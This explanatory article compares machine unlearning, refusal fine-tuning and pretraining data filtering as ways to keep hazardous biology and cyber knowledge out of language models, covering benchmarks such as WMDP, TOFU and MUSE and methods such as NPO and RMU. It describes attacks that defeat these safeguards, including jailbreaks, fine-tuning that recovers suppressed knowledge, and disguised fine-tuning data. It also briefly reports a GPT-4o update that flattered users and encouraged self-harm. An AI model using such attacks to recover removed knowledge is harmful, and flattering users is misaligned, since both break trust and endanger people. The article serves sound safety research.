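# Unlearning compared with refusal fine-tuning and pretraining data filtering

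## The three approaches and the attackers they face

A large language model learns to produce text by training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet. Some of that text deals with engineering viruses, making toxic chemicals or breaking into computers. Developers who don't want a model to share such knowledge have three main ways of changing the model itself. Pretraining data filtering removes documents or tokens on the subject before training begins. Refusal fine-tuning trains the model further so that it declines certain requests. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses the knowledge. Unlearning is the hardest to judge because it is meant to eliminate knowledge almost as thoroughly as filtering, without retraining the model from scratch.

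### How developers build a model, and where each approach acts

A model consists of layers of processing units, and its *weights* are the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and they stay fixed once training ends. When a user types a prompt, each layer computes intermediate numbers from it, called *activations*. The weights therefore store whatever the model retains from its training text, while the activations last only while the model processes a piece of text.

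Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the model on a huge, varied body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs much less computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards.

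Filtering removes hazardous material from the data before pretraining, so that an attacker has no hazardous knowledge to recover from the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) based their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* on the hypothesis that this ignorance would make harmful behaviour much harder to elicit than any later repair could. However, the developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before the most expensive step, and may not discover that the filter was bad until the end of a long training run.

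Refusal fine-tuning takes place after pretraining. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should refuse, and the model learns to refuse similar ones. The procedure is not designed to remove knowledge from the weights. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe refusal fine-tuning as the main safeguard in use. They also give the standard complaint against it, which is that users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse.

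Unlearning also acts on the trained model, but it aims to do much more. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines the goal as a system that no longer shows or retains the targeted knowledge and performs as well as before on everything unrelated. The idea comes from privacy law, where the task is to erase the influence of particular records, such as one person's data. Hazardous knowledge is harder to delimit, because nobody can list every sentence that contributes to an understanding of virology, and much of that understanding serves medicine.

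The original argument for unlearning was that, if it worked, a jailbreak would gain the attacker nothing because the model would no longer contain the knowledge. This argument depends on a distinction used throughout this comparison between *removed* knowledge, which cannot be recovered from the weights, and *suppressed* knowledge, which remains in the weights but does not appear in the model's answers. Until someone attacks the model, suppressed knowledge can look exactly like removed knowledge.

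### Forget sets, retain sets and the two usual tests

An unlearning method needs a *forget set* of texts on the knowledge the model should lose, such as papers on enhancing pandemic pathogens, and a *retain set* of texts on what it should keep, such as general biology. Li and colleagues drew their biology forget set from research papers on PubMed and their cybersecurity forget set from a crawl of the code-hosting site GitHub. The *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face lists about 24,500 documents in the biology set and 1,000 in the cybersecurity set. The researchers withheld the test questions from the method, so it had to generalise from a sample of documents to a whole field, as it would in real use.

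Li and colleagues collected retain text on biology and computing, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because their method worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. This makes training easier but provides little training signal about which parts of biology to spare.

Most researchers test whether the knowledge has gone with the benchmark that gave the paper its name, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It is a set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and it cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, on the assumption that a model ignorant of these will also be ignorant of the truly dangerous facts, which the questions avoid. Li and colleagues' final published version has 3,668 questions; the figure in early copies of the paper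 was 4,157. According to a project note that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, some cybersecurity questions were removed because they were too long to process conveniently, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse.

Research in this field mostly uses two parts of WMDP, the 1,273 questions on biology and the 1,987 on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Researchers usually take the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so the test can still detect knowledge in a model trained to refuse. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, although some questions can be answered from the options alone. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because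 building a weapon takes far more than recalling facts.

The usual check on general ability is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice papers for real examinations. They designed the test to measure what a model learns in pretraining, so it suits this purpose. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and leading models now score above 90%. MMLU is no longer hard for the best models, but it can still show whether a given model got worse after treatment.

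*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zephyr-7B, a small model common in this research, answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions and 58.1% of MMLU correctly before any protection. A good method should lower the WMDP score towards 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

But an average MMLU score can hide large drops in individual subjects. Unlearning is most likely to lower scores in virology and computer security, which are two of the 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a 30-point drop in virology would lower the average by about half a point. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the subjects unrelated to biology.

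### Four attackers

A safeguard is only as good as the attacks it survives, and attackers differ mainly in what they can touch.

The weakest attacker can only write prompts and see the model's outputs, not its internals. They may rephrase a request, borrow a published jailbreak, include worked examples or add a computer-generated string that disrupts the model's behavior. Li and colleagues had this attacker in mind when they chose WMDP questions as their main measure. Refusal fine-tuning has to withstand these prompts because it leaves the underlying knowledge intact.

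Another attacker supplies the hazardous material, either by pasting a document into the prompt or by connecting the model to a search tool. The model then only needs to read and explain it. Filtering gives no protection here because it is designed to remove knowledge, not the ability to read. Refusal fine-tuning might still help, since it responds to the request and does not depend on what the weights contain. How much this attacker gains is debatable, since someone with a search tool could also use it without the model.

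The remaining two attackers can train the model further. One fine-tunes it on text unrelated to the hazardous subject, such as ordinary Wikipedia articles. This attack requires little compute and is the most informative of the four, because unrelated text cannot teach a model virology. If the model answers virology questions well afterwards, the safeguard had only suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights. On this reasoning, Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if someone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that carry little or no information about the target. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork does the same thing as this attacker and may remove a safeguard without noticing.

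The strongest attacker fine-tunes the model on the hazardous subject itself, which takes suitable text, computing power and some skill. No safeguard can prevent this indefinitely, because a model that can still be trained can also be trained on this subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. It is therefore useful to measure how much training the attacker needs, and whether a protected model regains the knowledge faster than a model that was never trained on the subject acquires it.

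Anyone who holds the weights can also delete selected connections, alter the activations while the model runs, or combine methods, for example by fine-tuning the model and then giving it documents. These methods all require the same kind of access as fine-tuning.

### What closed and open developers can block

How a developer releases a model determines which of these people it has to worry about. With a *closed-weight* model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface (API). With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and modify them.

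| Attacker | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can only prompt | The developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, close accounts and patch the model | Users can switch off any external filter; only safeguards inside the weights remain |
| Supplies documents or a search tool | The developer can screen what enters the prompt and restrict the tools it offers | Users can attach any tool or document |
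| Fine-tunes on unrelated text | The developer can decline to offer fine-tuning, or test and re-protect the model afterwards | The developer has no means of preventing it |
| Fine-tunes on the hazardous subject | The developer can decline to offer fine-tuning, or screen the training data | The developer can only make it slower and costlier |

The powers listed in the closed column work imperfectly; filters, for example, do not catch everything. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service on closed models, which makes the two stronger attackers a threat again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that such services can override a hosted model's safeguards. The developer can inspect the customer's training data, but customers can disguise it, and detecting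 this reliably remains an unsolved problem.

Closed developers can withdraw a model version after release, an advantage that no filter or training method can replace. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released openly and which Casper and colleagues record as having more than three million downloads a month. Developers cannot recall weights once they are public, but they can delay that point by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a broader group and API users, and released the full weights last.

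Open release also makes weak and strong attackers harder to separate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They stress that these groups interact, since a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Robustness against prompting alone is therefore worth little in an open-weight model if fine-tuning undoes it, because someone has to do that fine-tuning only once.

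### When unlearning would be worth the trouble

Li and colleagues made the original case for unlearning over refusal fine-tuning and filtering. They argued that refusal fine-tuning fails because attackers can jailbreak the model, and that filtering fails because users can restore the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also restore knowledge to an unlearned model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this in open models. Their objection to filtering therefore favors unlearning only for a closed developer, who can let a customer fine-tune the model and then apply unlearning before deploying it. Filtering takes place before the model is trained, so it cannot remove knowledge that fine-tuning adds later.

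The case for unlearning thus has two parts, which need separate evidence. The first is that unlearning is more robust than refusal fine-tuning. Both methods start from the same trained model, and developers already train their models to refuse. Unlearning also requires a forget set and a retain set, and it risks damaging related useful knowledge. A developer has no reason to take on this extra work and risk unless unlearning holds up better than refusal fine-tuning against at least one of the four attackers.

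The case for unlearning over filtering is that it costs less and is more flexible. It does not require a new pretraining run. People who never controlled the pretraining data can use it, and it can address a hazard discovered after the model is finished. It also allows a developer to keep two versions, an unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users such as virologists or security staff. These advantages might justify unlearning even where it is somewhat less robust than filtering, provided that the developer's likely attackers cannot exploit the difference.

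Both comparisons are fair only when the models have lost the same amount of general ability. Any method can reach 25% on WMDP by damaging the model so badly that it also scores 25% on MMLU.

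## Retraining without the data as the standard of success

The oldest way to judge whether unlearning has worked is to compare the unlearned model with a *retrained reference model*, which is trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. The retrained model can't know anything that only the forget set could have taught it. Researchers studying hazardous knowledge almost never have such a model, so they base their claims of success on weaker comparisons.

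### Where the standard came from

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang asked in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* how a trained system could run as if a piece of data had never existed. One reason to want this was privacy, and another was security, since an attacker may plant false examples in a malware detector's training data. A third was to stop irrelevant recommendations. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, then kept receiving news about a television show the friend had searched for.

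Retraining solves all of these problems, but it is slow. One malware detector needed more than a day to retrain without a single polluted sample. Cao and Yang cut this to under a second by changing how the detector learned. Some simple algorithms learn only from a small number of sums over their training data. A spam filter, for example, may store only how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To forget one message, the operator subtracts its words from the counts, and the filter is then exactly what it would have been without that message.

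A neural network keeps no such counts. Every training step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced, so the effect of one document spreads into everything that follows, and nobody knows how to subtract it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore still relied on retraining but tried to reduce the computation it requires. They split the data into shards, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data. On a simple dataset this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On the image collection ImageNet it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, although starting from an already trained network recovered most of the loss. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) consider the computation required by methods of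 this kind prohibitive for large language models.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two training runs on identical data end with different weights because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. It therefore makes no sense to require an unlearned model to equal one particular retrained model. Bourtoule and colleagues instead compare distributions, meaning all the models that a procedure might produce and how probable each one is.

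Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the data that remain when F is taken out of D. Let U be the model that comes from training on D and then unlearning F, and let T be the model that comes from training on R alone. Exact unlearning means that

P(U) = P(T)

where P stands for the probability distribution over possible models. If this holds, even someone who inspects every weight finds no evidence that F was ever in the training data.

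Approximate unlearning allows a stated difference:

Dist(P(U), P(T)) ≤ τ

Here Dist is some measure of how far apart two distributions are, and τ is the tolerance. This general form comes from Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, who note that many measures of distance are reasonable as long as the comparison is always with retraining. A popular choice borrows from differential privacy, a method of limiting what a model reveals about any one record. It requires, for every set S of possible models, that

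Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · Pr(T ∈ S) + δ

and that the same holds with U and T exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance after retraining can have at most about an 11% chance after unlearning. Differential privacy itself makes a different promise. It caps the influence of each record during training, but the cap is above zero, whereas exact unlearning requires no influence at all. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, a cap of zero would prevent the model from learning anything.

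Dist can measure the difference between two models' weights or between their outputs on some set of prompts. In practice, nearly everyone compares outputs. But two models can give almost the same outputs from very different weights, which matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one has its weights.

### Why hazardous-knowledge research lacks a reference

Pretraining a large model a second time is usually too expensive. Hu and colleagues write that retraining is also hard because researchers often have no access to the original training data, and because they can't trace a model's behaviour to particular documents.

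Even with unlimited money for retraining, it would be unclear which documents to leave out. The formulas above require F to be a definite part of D, but there is no complete list of documents for a subject such as virology. The papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget set only sample the field, and a given model may not have trained on them at all. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set a partial proxy, because similar information may lie elsewhere in the training data. It distinguishes *data-level* unlearning, which makes a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents, from *knowledge-level* unlearning, which removes everything the model could have learned or derived from them.

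A model retrained without exactly the papers in that biology set would meet the strict definition, but it would probably still know a good deal of virology from textbooks, reviews and other papers that report the same findings. That would be enough for a deletion request but not for safety. A safety researcher needs to compare against a model trained without anything on the subject, and somebody first has to decide where the subject ends. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where the model could lose only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. That decision is a matter of policy and can't be derived from the training data.

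### Benchmarks small enough to retrain

Researchers can obtain a retrained model for comparison by testing unlearning on a smaller problem. They fine-tune a model on new information, then use unlearning methods to remove part of it. Retraining then requires repeating only the fine-tuning, without the data to be removed.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, so that no existing model could know them. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors with four unlearning methods. For comparison, they fine-tuned reference models in the same way but left those authors out.

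Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the reference model using the *truth ratio*. For each question, the researcher divides the average probability that a model assigns to several wrong answers by the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer, with an adjustment for length. If a model gives the correct genre of an author's books a probability of 0.4 and the wrong genres 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.25. If the model has no information about the genre, the ratio is around 1. The researcher collects these ratios over the whole forget set for both models and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value *forget quality*. If it is below 0.05,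 researchers usually conclude that the models differ.

None of the four methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. Some did on the larger tasks, but those models had become unusable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported 0.99 on the two-author task, close to the maximum. Its method adjusts the model's output scores during text generation. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as external filters because they leave the original weights unchanged. A model can therefore match the reference almost perfectly on this test with nothing removed from its weights. The two-author task also has only 40 questions, so the test can easily miss a real difference, and a high p-value does not prove that two models are the same.

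Real text replaces the invented authors in the benchmark of Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*. They used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and picked base models that had not trained on either. They fine-tuned one copy of each base model on both the forget and the retain text, and another copy, the reference, on the retain text alone. Of their six criteria, the one on privacy makes the most direct use of the reference. It relies on *membership inference*, an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. The success of the attack is summarised by a number called the AUC, which is 0.5 when the guesses are no better than chance. The measure is

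PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

and the ideal value is zero. A large negative value means that the model still predicts the forget text suspiciously well. A large positive value means that it predicts the text suspiciously badly, which also gives away that somebody has tampered with it. On the news articles the untreated model scored −99.8%, and most of the eight unlearning methods ended up far from zero on one side or the other. The closest, at 5.2%, was plain gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the forget text less probable. That model had collapsed. It scored zero on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

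The two benchmarks most relevant to safety have no model retrained without the data to compare against. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, and RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) tests for facts about 200 famous people. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) notes that both start from off-the-shelf models and do not specify a body of text whose influence should be removed.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Where the model learned it | Retrained reference |
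|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Fine-tuning by the researchers | Same fine-tuning without the chosen authors |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning by the researchers | Same fine-tuning without the forget text |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining by the developer | None |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | Pretraining by the developer | None |

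Researchers who use WMDP aim instead for the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model ignorant of the subject might do somewhat better than that, if only because ordinary biology knowledge may rule out a wrong option or two. If an unlearned model scores 30%, the score alone doesn't show whether some hazardous knowledge remains or whether an ignorant model would have scored the same.

TOFU and MUSE use less realistic setups so that they can include a reference model trained without the data. In TOFU, a model learns about each invented author from 20 question-and-answer pairs at the very end of its training, whereas it learns virology from many documents spread throughout pretraining. The invented authors may be much easier to remove, so success on TOFU is weak evidence of success on WMDP.

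### When a lower score is a worse match

If the standard is a model retrained without the forget set, an unlearned model should score about the same as that model on questions about the forget set. The retrained model doesn't score zero on those questions, yet many evaluations treat less knowledge as always better.

MUSE grades answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions about the forgotten news articles, the untreated model scored 63.9 and the retrained reference scored 33.1. The reference had never trained on those articles, but a sensible guess in the right form earns partial credit. For example, the correct answer to one TOFU question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that has never come across this author might guess the same sentence with "Romance"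 at the end and get eight of the ten words right. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on TOFU's questions before it had trained on any of the authors.

Now imagine a developer who trains the untreated MUSE model to reply "I can't help with that" to every question about the forgotten articles. Its score falls to about zero. If lower is better, this model beats the reference by 33 points. Measured by distance from the reference, it does badly:

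| Model | Score on forget questions | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.9 | 30.8 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 0 |
| Blanket refusal (hypothetical) | about 0 | about 33 |

On this measure, refusal fine-tuning moved the model slightly further from the reference than it was before. A method that brought the score down to 35 would match the reference far better, though it would look far less thorough. Anyone who maps the refusals can also work out what was in the forget set, because a model that had never trained on the articles would have no reason to decline questions about them in particular.

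Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods with a retrained reference model on TOFU, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. A method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer scored 0.56 on their forgetting scale, where higher means that the model shows less knowledge. The retrained reference scored 0.31. On privacy tests based on membership inference, the reference scored 1.00 and the refusing model 0.06. SimNPO, which directly lowers the probability of the forget answers, came much closer to the reference, with 0.32 for forgetting and 0.63 for privacy. Incoherence, like refusal, can produce low scores. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports that competing methods fell well below the retrained model's ROUGE score on TOFU because most of their answers were nonsense.

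Refusal can still be a good safeguard, and a developer worried about weapons may well prefer a model that refuses to answer over one that guesses. But a very low score on the forget questions is not evidence that the training data no longer influence the model.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should use "unlearning" only for retraining-equivalence on a precisely specified forget set. They would call lowering the probability of certain outputs "suppression." Scrambling a model's internal activations would be "obfuscation," which would include RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. Training a model to say "I don't know" would be "refusal," a branch of alignment.

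The best argument for this standard is that a model can keep a skill even after it stops reproducing the examples it learned the skill from. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, and later has to unlearn them. The model could refuse to reproduce any of those solutions and still be better at mathematics for having trained on them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, a properly unlearned model has to lose it too, and a test that only asks for the original solutions wouldn't detect whether it had.

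Yoon and colleagues defend retraining as the standard against the objection that it is useless in practice because nobody can retrain a frontier model to check. They reply that a standard still applies when it is hard to meet. Researchers who lack a retrained model should name the best available substitute and say what it approximates: a repeat of the fine-tuning stage alone, a retraining study at smaller scale, or a saved copy of the model from before the forget data came in. If they have no substitute, they should claim something weaker, such as that the model no longer discloses the information. Yoon and colleagues would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that "data unlearning" always meant equivalence to retraining.

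This is a sound rule for reporting results, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe. Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds if particular documents have left no trace, while a developer worried about weapons wants to know whether an attacker can get the knowledge out. The biology papers above show that a model can meet the strict definition and still give an attacker the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues accept this. They say that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer if the same information appears in the remaining data, and that stopping it is a matter of policy. Jia and colleagues use "unlearning" for both aims and state which they mean, and research on WMDP mostly uses the word in the looser sense. In either sense, a claim of unlearning is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the comparison model.

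### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method that matched the retrained reference on every output would also remove the knowledge. They used models small enough to train from scratch. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted knowledge. Their retrained reference, which they call an oracle, had the same design but was trained only on the English.

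Lee, Foote and colleagues then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model, until the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token nearly matched the reference's on both Korean and English text. No real developer could do this, because it requires the reference model, which unlearning is meant to replace. As a control, they trained another model to copy the same outputs, starting from random weights.

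Finally, they attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and recorded the attacker's best result at each stage. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the reference did, while the control relearned it at about the same pace as the reference. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which models of 300 million parameters had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

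The control makes the result convincing. Both copies learned from the same outputs, so those outputs can't have been what taught one of them Korean. The copies differed in their starting weights, and the one that had once learned Korean evidently kept much of it through the training that hid it. Its knowledge was suppressed. (The slow relearning of the control also suggests a remedy, which is to train a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one.)

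These models are tiny, and Korean made up half of their training data, whereas hazardous biology is a very small share of a real model's. The size of the gap may not carry over to real models, but there is some evidence for its direction at a larger scale. Dorna and colleagues took one-billion-parameter models that appeared, from their ROUGE scores, to have forgotten TOFU's fictional authors. They then fine-tuned these models and the retrained reference on the forget set. The unlearned models scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means they recovered no faster than the reference.

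For a closed model that users can only prompt, it might be enough for the outputs to closely match the reference model's. An open-weight model must also relearn the removed material as slowly as the reference model does, because an attacker can train it further. Checking this requires attacking a reference model too.

Pretraining data filtering can produce an approximation of a model retrained without the data. Lee, Foote and colleagues define their oracle as a model trained on the original data after perfect filtering of everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Real filters let some hazardous documents through and discard some harmless ones, so a filtered model may know slightly more about the subject than this oracle and slightly less about related subjects. A developer who trains two models by the same recipe, one on filtered data and one on everything, as O'Brien and colleagues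 did, can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and then attack both to recover the knowledge. If the unlearned model regains the knowledge sooner than the filtered one, its weights still held some of it. The test requires such a pair, since a filtered model is a poor reference for an unlearned model of another size or with different training data.

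## How unlearning methods change a trained model

Few researchers can retrain a large model, so they fine-tune the finished one until it stops showing the knowledge. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number calculated from how the model handles some text. The size and direction of each step come from the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Unlearning methods differ mainly in their losses. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO) make the forget text less probable as output. RMU and circuit breaking disrupt the activations inside the model while it processes such text.

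### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training the model reads a passage and gives a probability p to the token that really comes next. The loss is −log p, which is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and falls to zero as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set:

L_GA = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

Here x is a question or the text so far, and y is the continuation the model should unlearn. Lowering this loss makes y less probable.

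This loss is a problem because it has no lowest value. It is −2.3 at p = 0.1, −4.6 at p = 0.01 and −6.9 at p = 0.001, and it falls by another 2.3 with every further tenfold cut in p. A model with no information about which of 32,000 tokens came next would give each a probability of about 0.00003. Gradient ascent pushes the right token's probability below that level, which produces a model that avoids the token instead of one that doesn't know it.

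The updates in gradient ascent also don't shrink as the model forgets. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so it shrinks as the model improves. Gradient ascent has the same factor, but it drives p toward zero, so the factor rises toward 1 and stays there. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can then grow without limit in simple feedforward networks. The weights that encode the forget text also encode much else, so continued gradient ascent eventually destroys both.

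The loss also does not specify what the model should output instead of the right token. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can reduce that token's probability either by lowering its score or by raising the scores of other tokens.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the outcome of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". They tracked the method on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When the task was to forget two authors, the model matched the retrained reference model best at the sixth training step, and the match then deteriorated sharply. On a larger task, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on retain text exploded within tens of steps. A developer could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied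 from case to case, with no pattern they could identify.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes gradient ascent as further training that raises the loss on the forget set without necessarily removing the internal representations of the information. Gradient ascent was usually justified as running training backwards, but it doesn't reverse the original training steps, because those started from earlier weights and the model has since learned from a great deal of other text.

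### Gradient difference

The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on retain text:

L_GD = L_GA + λ · (average of −log p(y | x) over the retain set)

The coefficient λ sets how much the retain text counts. If a training step on virology papers makes the model worse at ordinary English, the second term rises and later steps correct the damage.

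Adding a retain term helps, as Maini and colleagues found when they introduced TOFU. But the forget term can still fall without limit, so a large enough gain on the forget text outweighs any fixed amount of damage on the retain examples. The retain term also protects only what its examples represent. A developer who fills the retain set with encyclopaedia articles gets little warning if the model becomes worse at writing code.

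Researchers disagree about how much the retain term stabilises training. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* presents an analysis in which the retain term balances gradient ascent and the model settles, though at a precarious point. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, gradient ascent with a retain term still collapsed. On the two-author task, it reached its best result at the sixth step, as plain gradient ascent did, and then declined.

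### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the pressure itself had to fade. They started from direct preference optimisation, a way of training a model to prefer one answer over another, and dropped the preferred answer so that only the unwanted one remained. The resulting loss depends on the ratio

r = p_now(y | x) ÷ p_original(y | x)

which compares the probability of the forget answer in the current model with its probability before unlearning began. (Papers on NPO call the original model the "reference model". It is the model that still has the knowledge, and not the retrained reference model of the previous section.) The loss is

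L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. As r approaches zero, the logarithm approaches log 1, which is zero, so this loss has a floor.

Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

W = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO's gradient is the same size as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less probable.

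| r, current ÷ original probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

The push fades more slowly when β is smaller, and NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. NPO weights each example separately, so training concentrates on the answers the model still gives.

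The fading is faster than it may look because the ratio covers the whole answer. The probability of a 20-token answer is the product of 20 token probabilities, so if each falls by a fifth, r is already about 0.01. NPO therefore makes a particular answer unlikely and then changes the model very little. Anything else in the weights that encodes the same fact may remain unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO is more stable than gradient ascent for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

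The results on TOFU agree with this. When the model had to forget 10 authors, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05, the usual threshold. With 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term passed that threshold while keeping most of the model's general ability. After Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the retain term, the method could make the model forget 180 of the 200 authors. These tests cover only invented authors from the last stage of training, and the paper does not test the removal of hazardous knowledge.

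The researchers were surprised that raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general ability, although a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then answers a question about a forgotten author with a fluent but false sentence, much as a model that had never trained on that author would. But *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies a weakness in NPO, which gives no direct signal about what the replacement answer should be.

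Other losses stop the push altogether. *BLADE* (2026) uses

loss = max(0, τ · log V − H)

for each token. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a chosen fraction of that maximum. Once the model is uncertain enough, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. This is closer to a definition of ignorance than a vanishing probability is, though a model that had never trained on a subject would still make educated guesses about it.

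### RMU

RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, targets the activations at one fairly early layer rather than the output probabilities. It trains the model to make these activations abnormally large when the text is hazardous, so the later layers can't process them properly.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random vector u once, before training starts. This vector has length one, and all its entries are positive or zero. The two parts of the loss are

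L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖A_new − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖A_new − A_old‖²

and the total is

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

A_new and A_old are the activations of the updated and frozen models at the chosen layer, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two vectors. The forget term moves the activations for every hazardous token towards the same point, c·u. The retain term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

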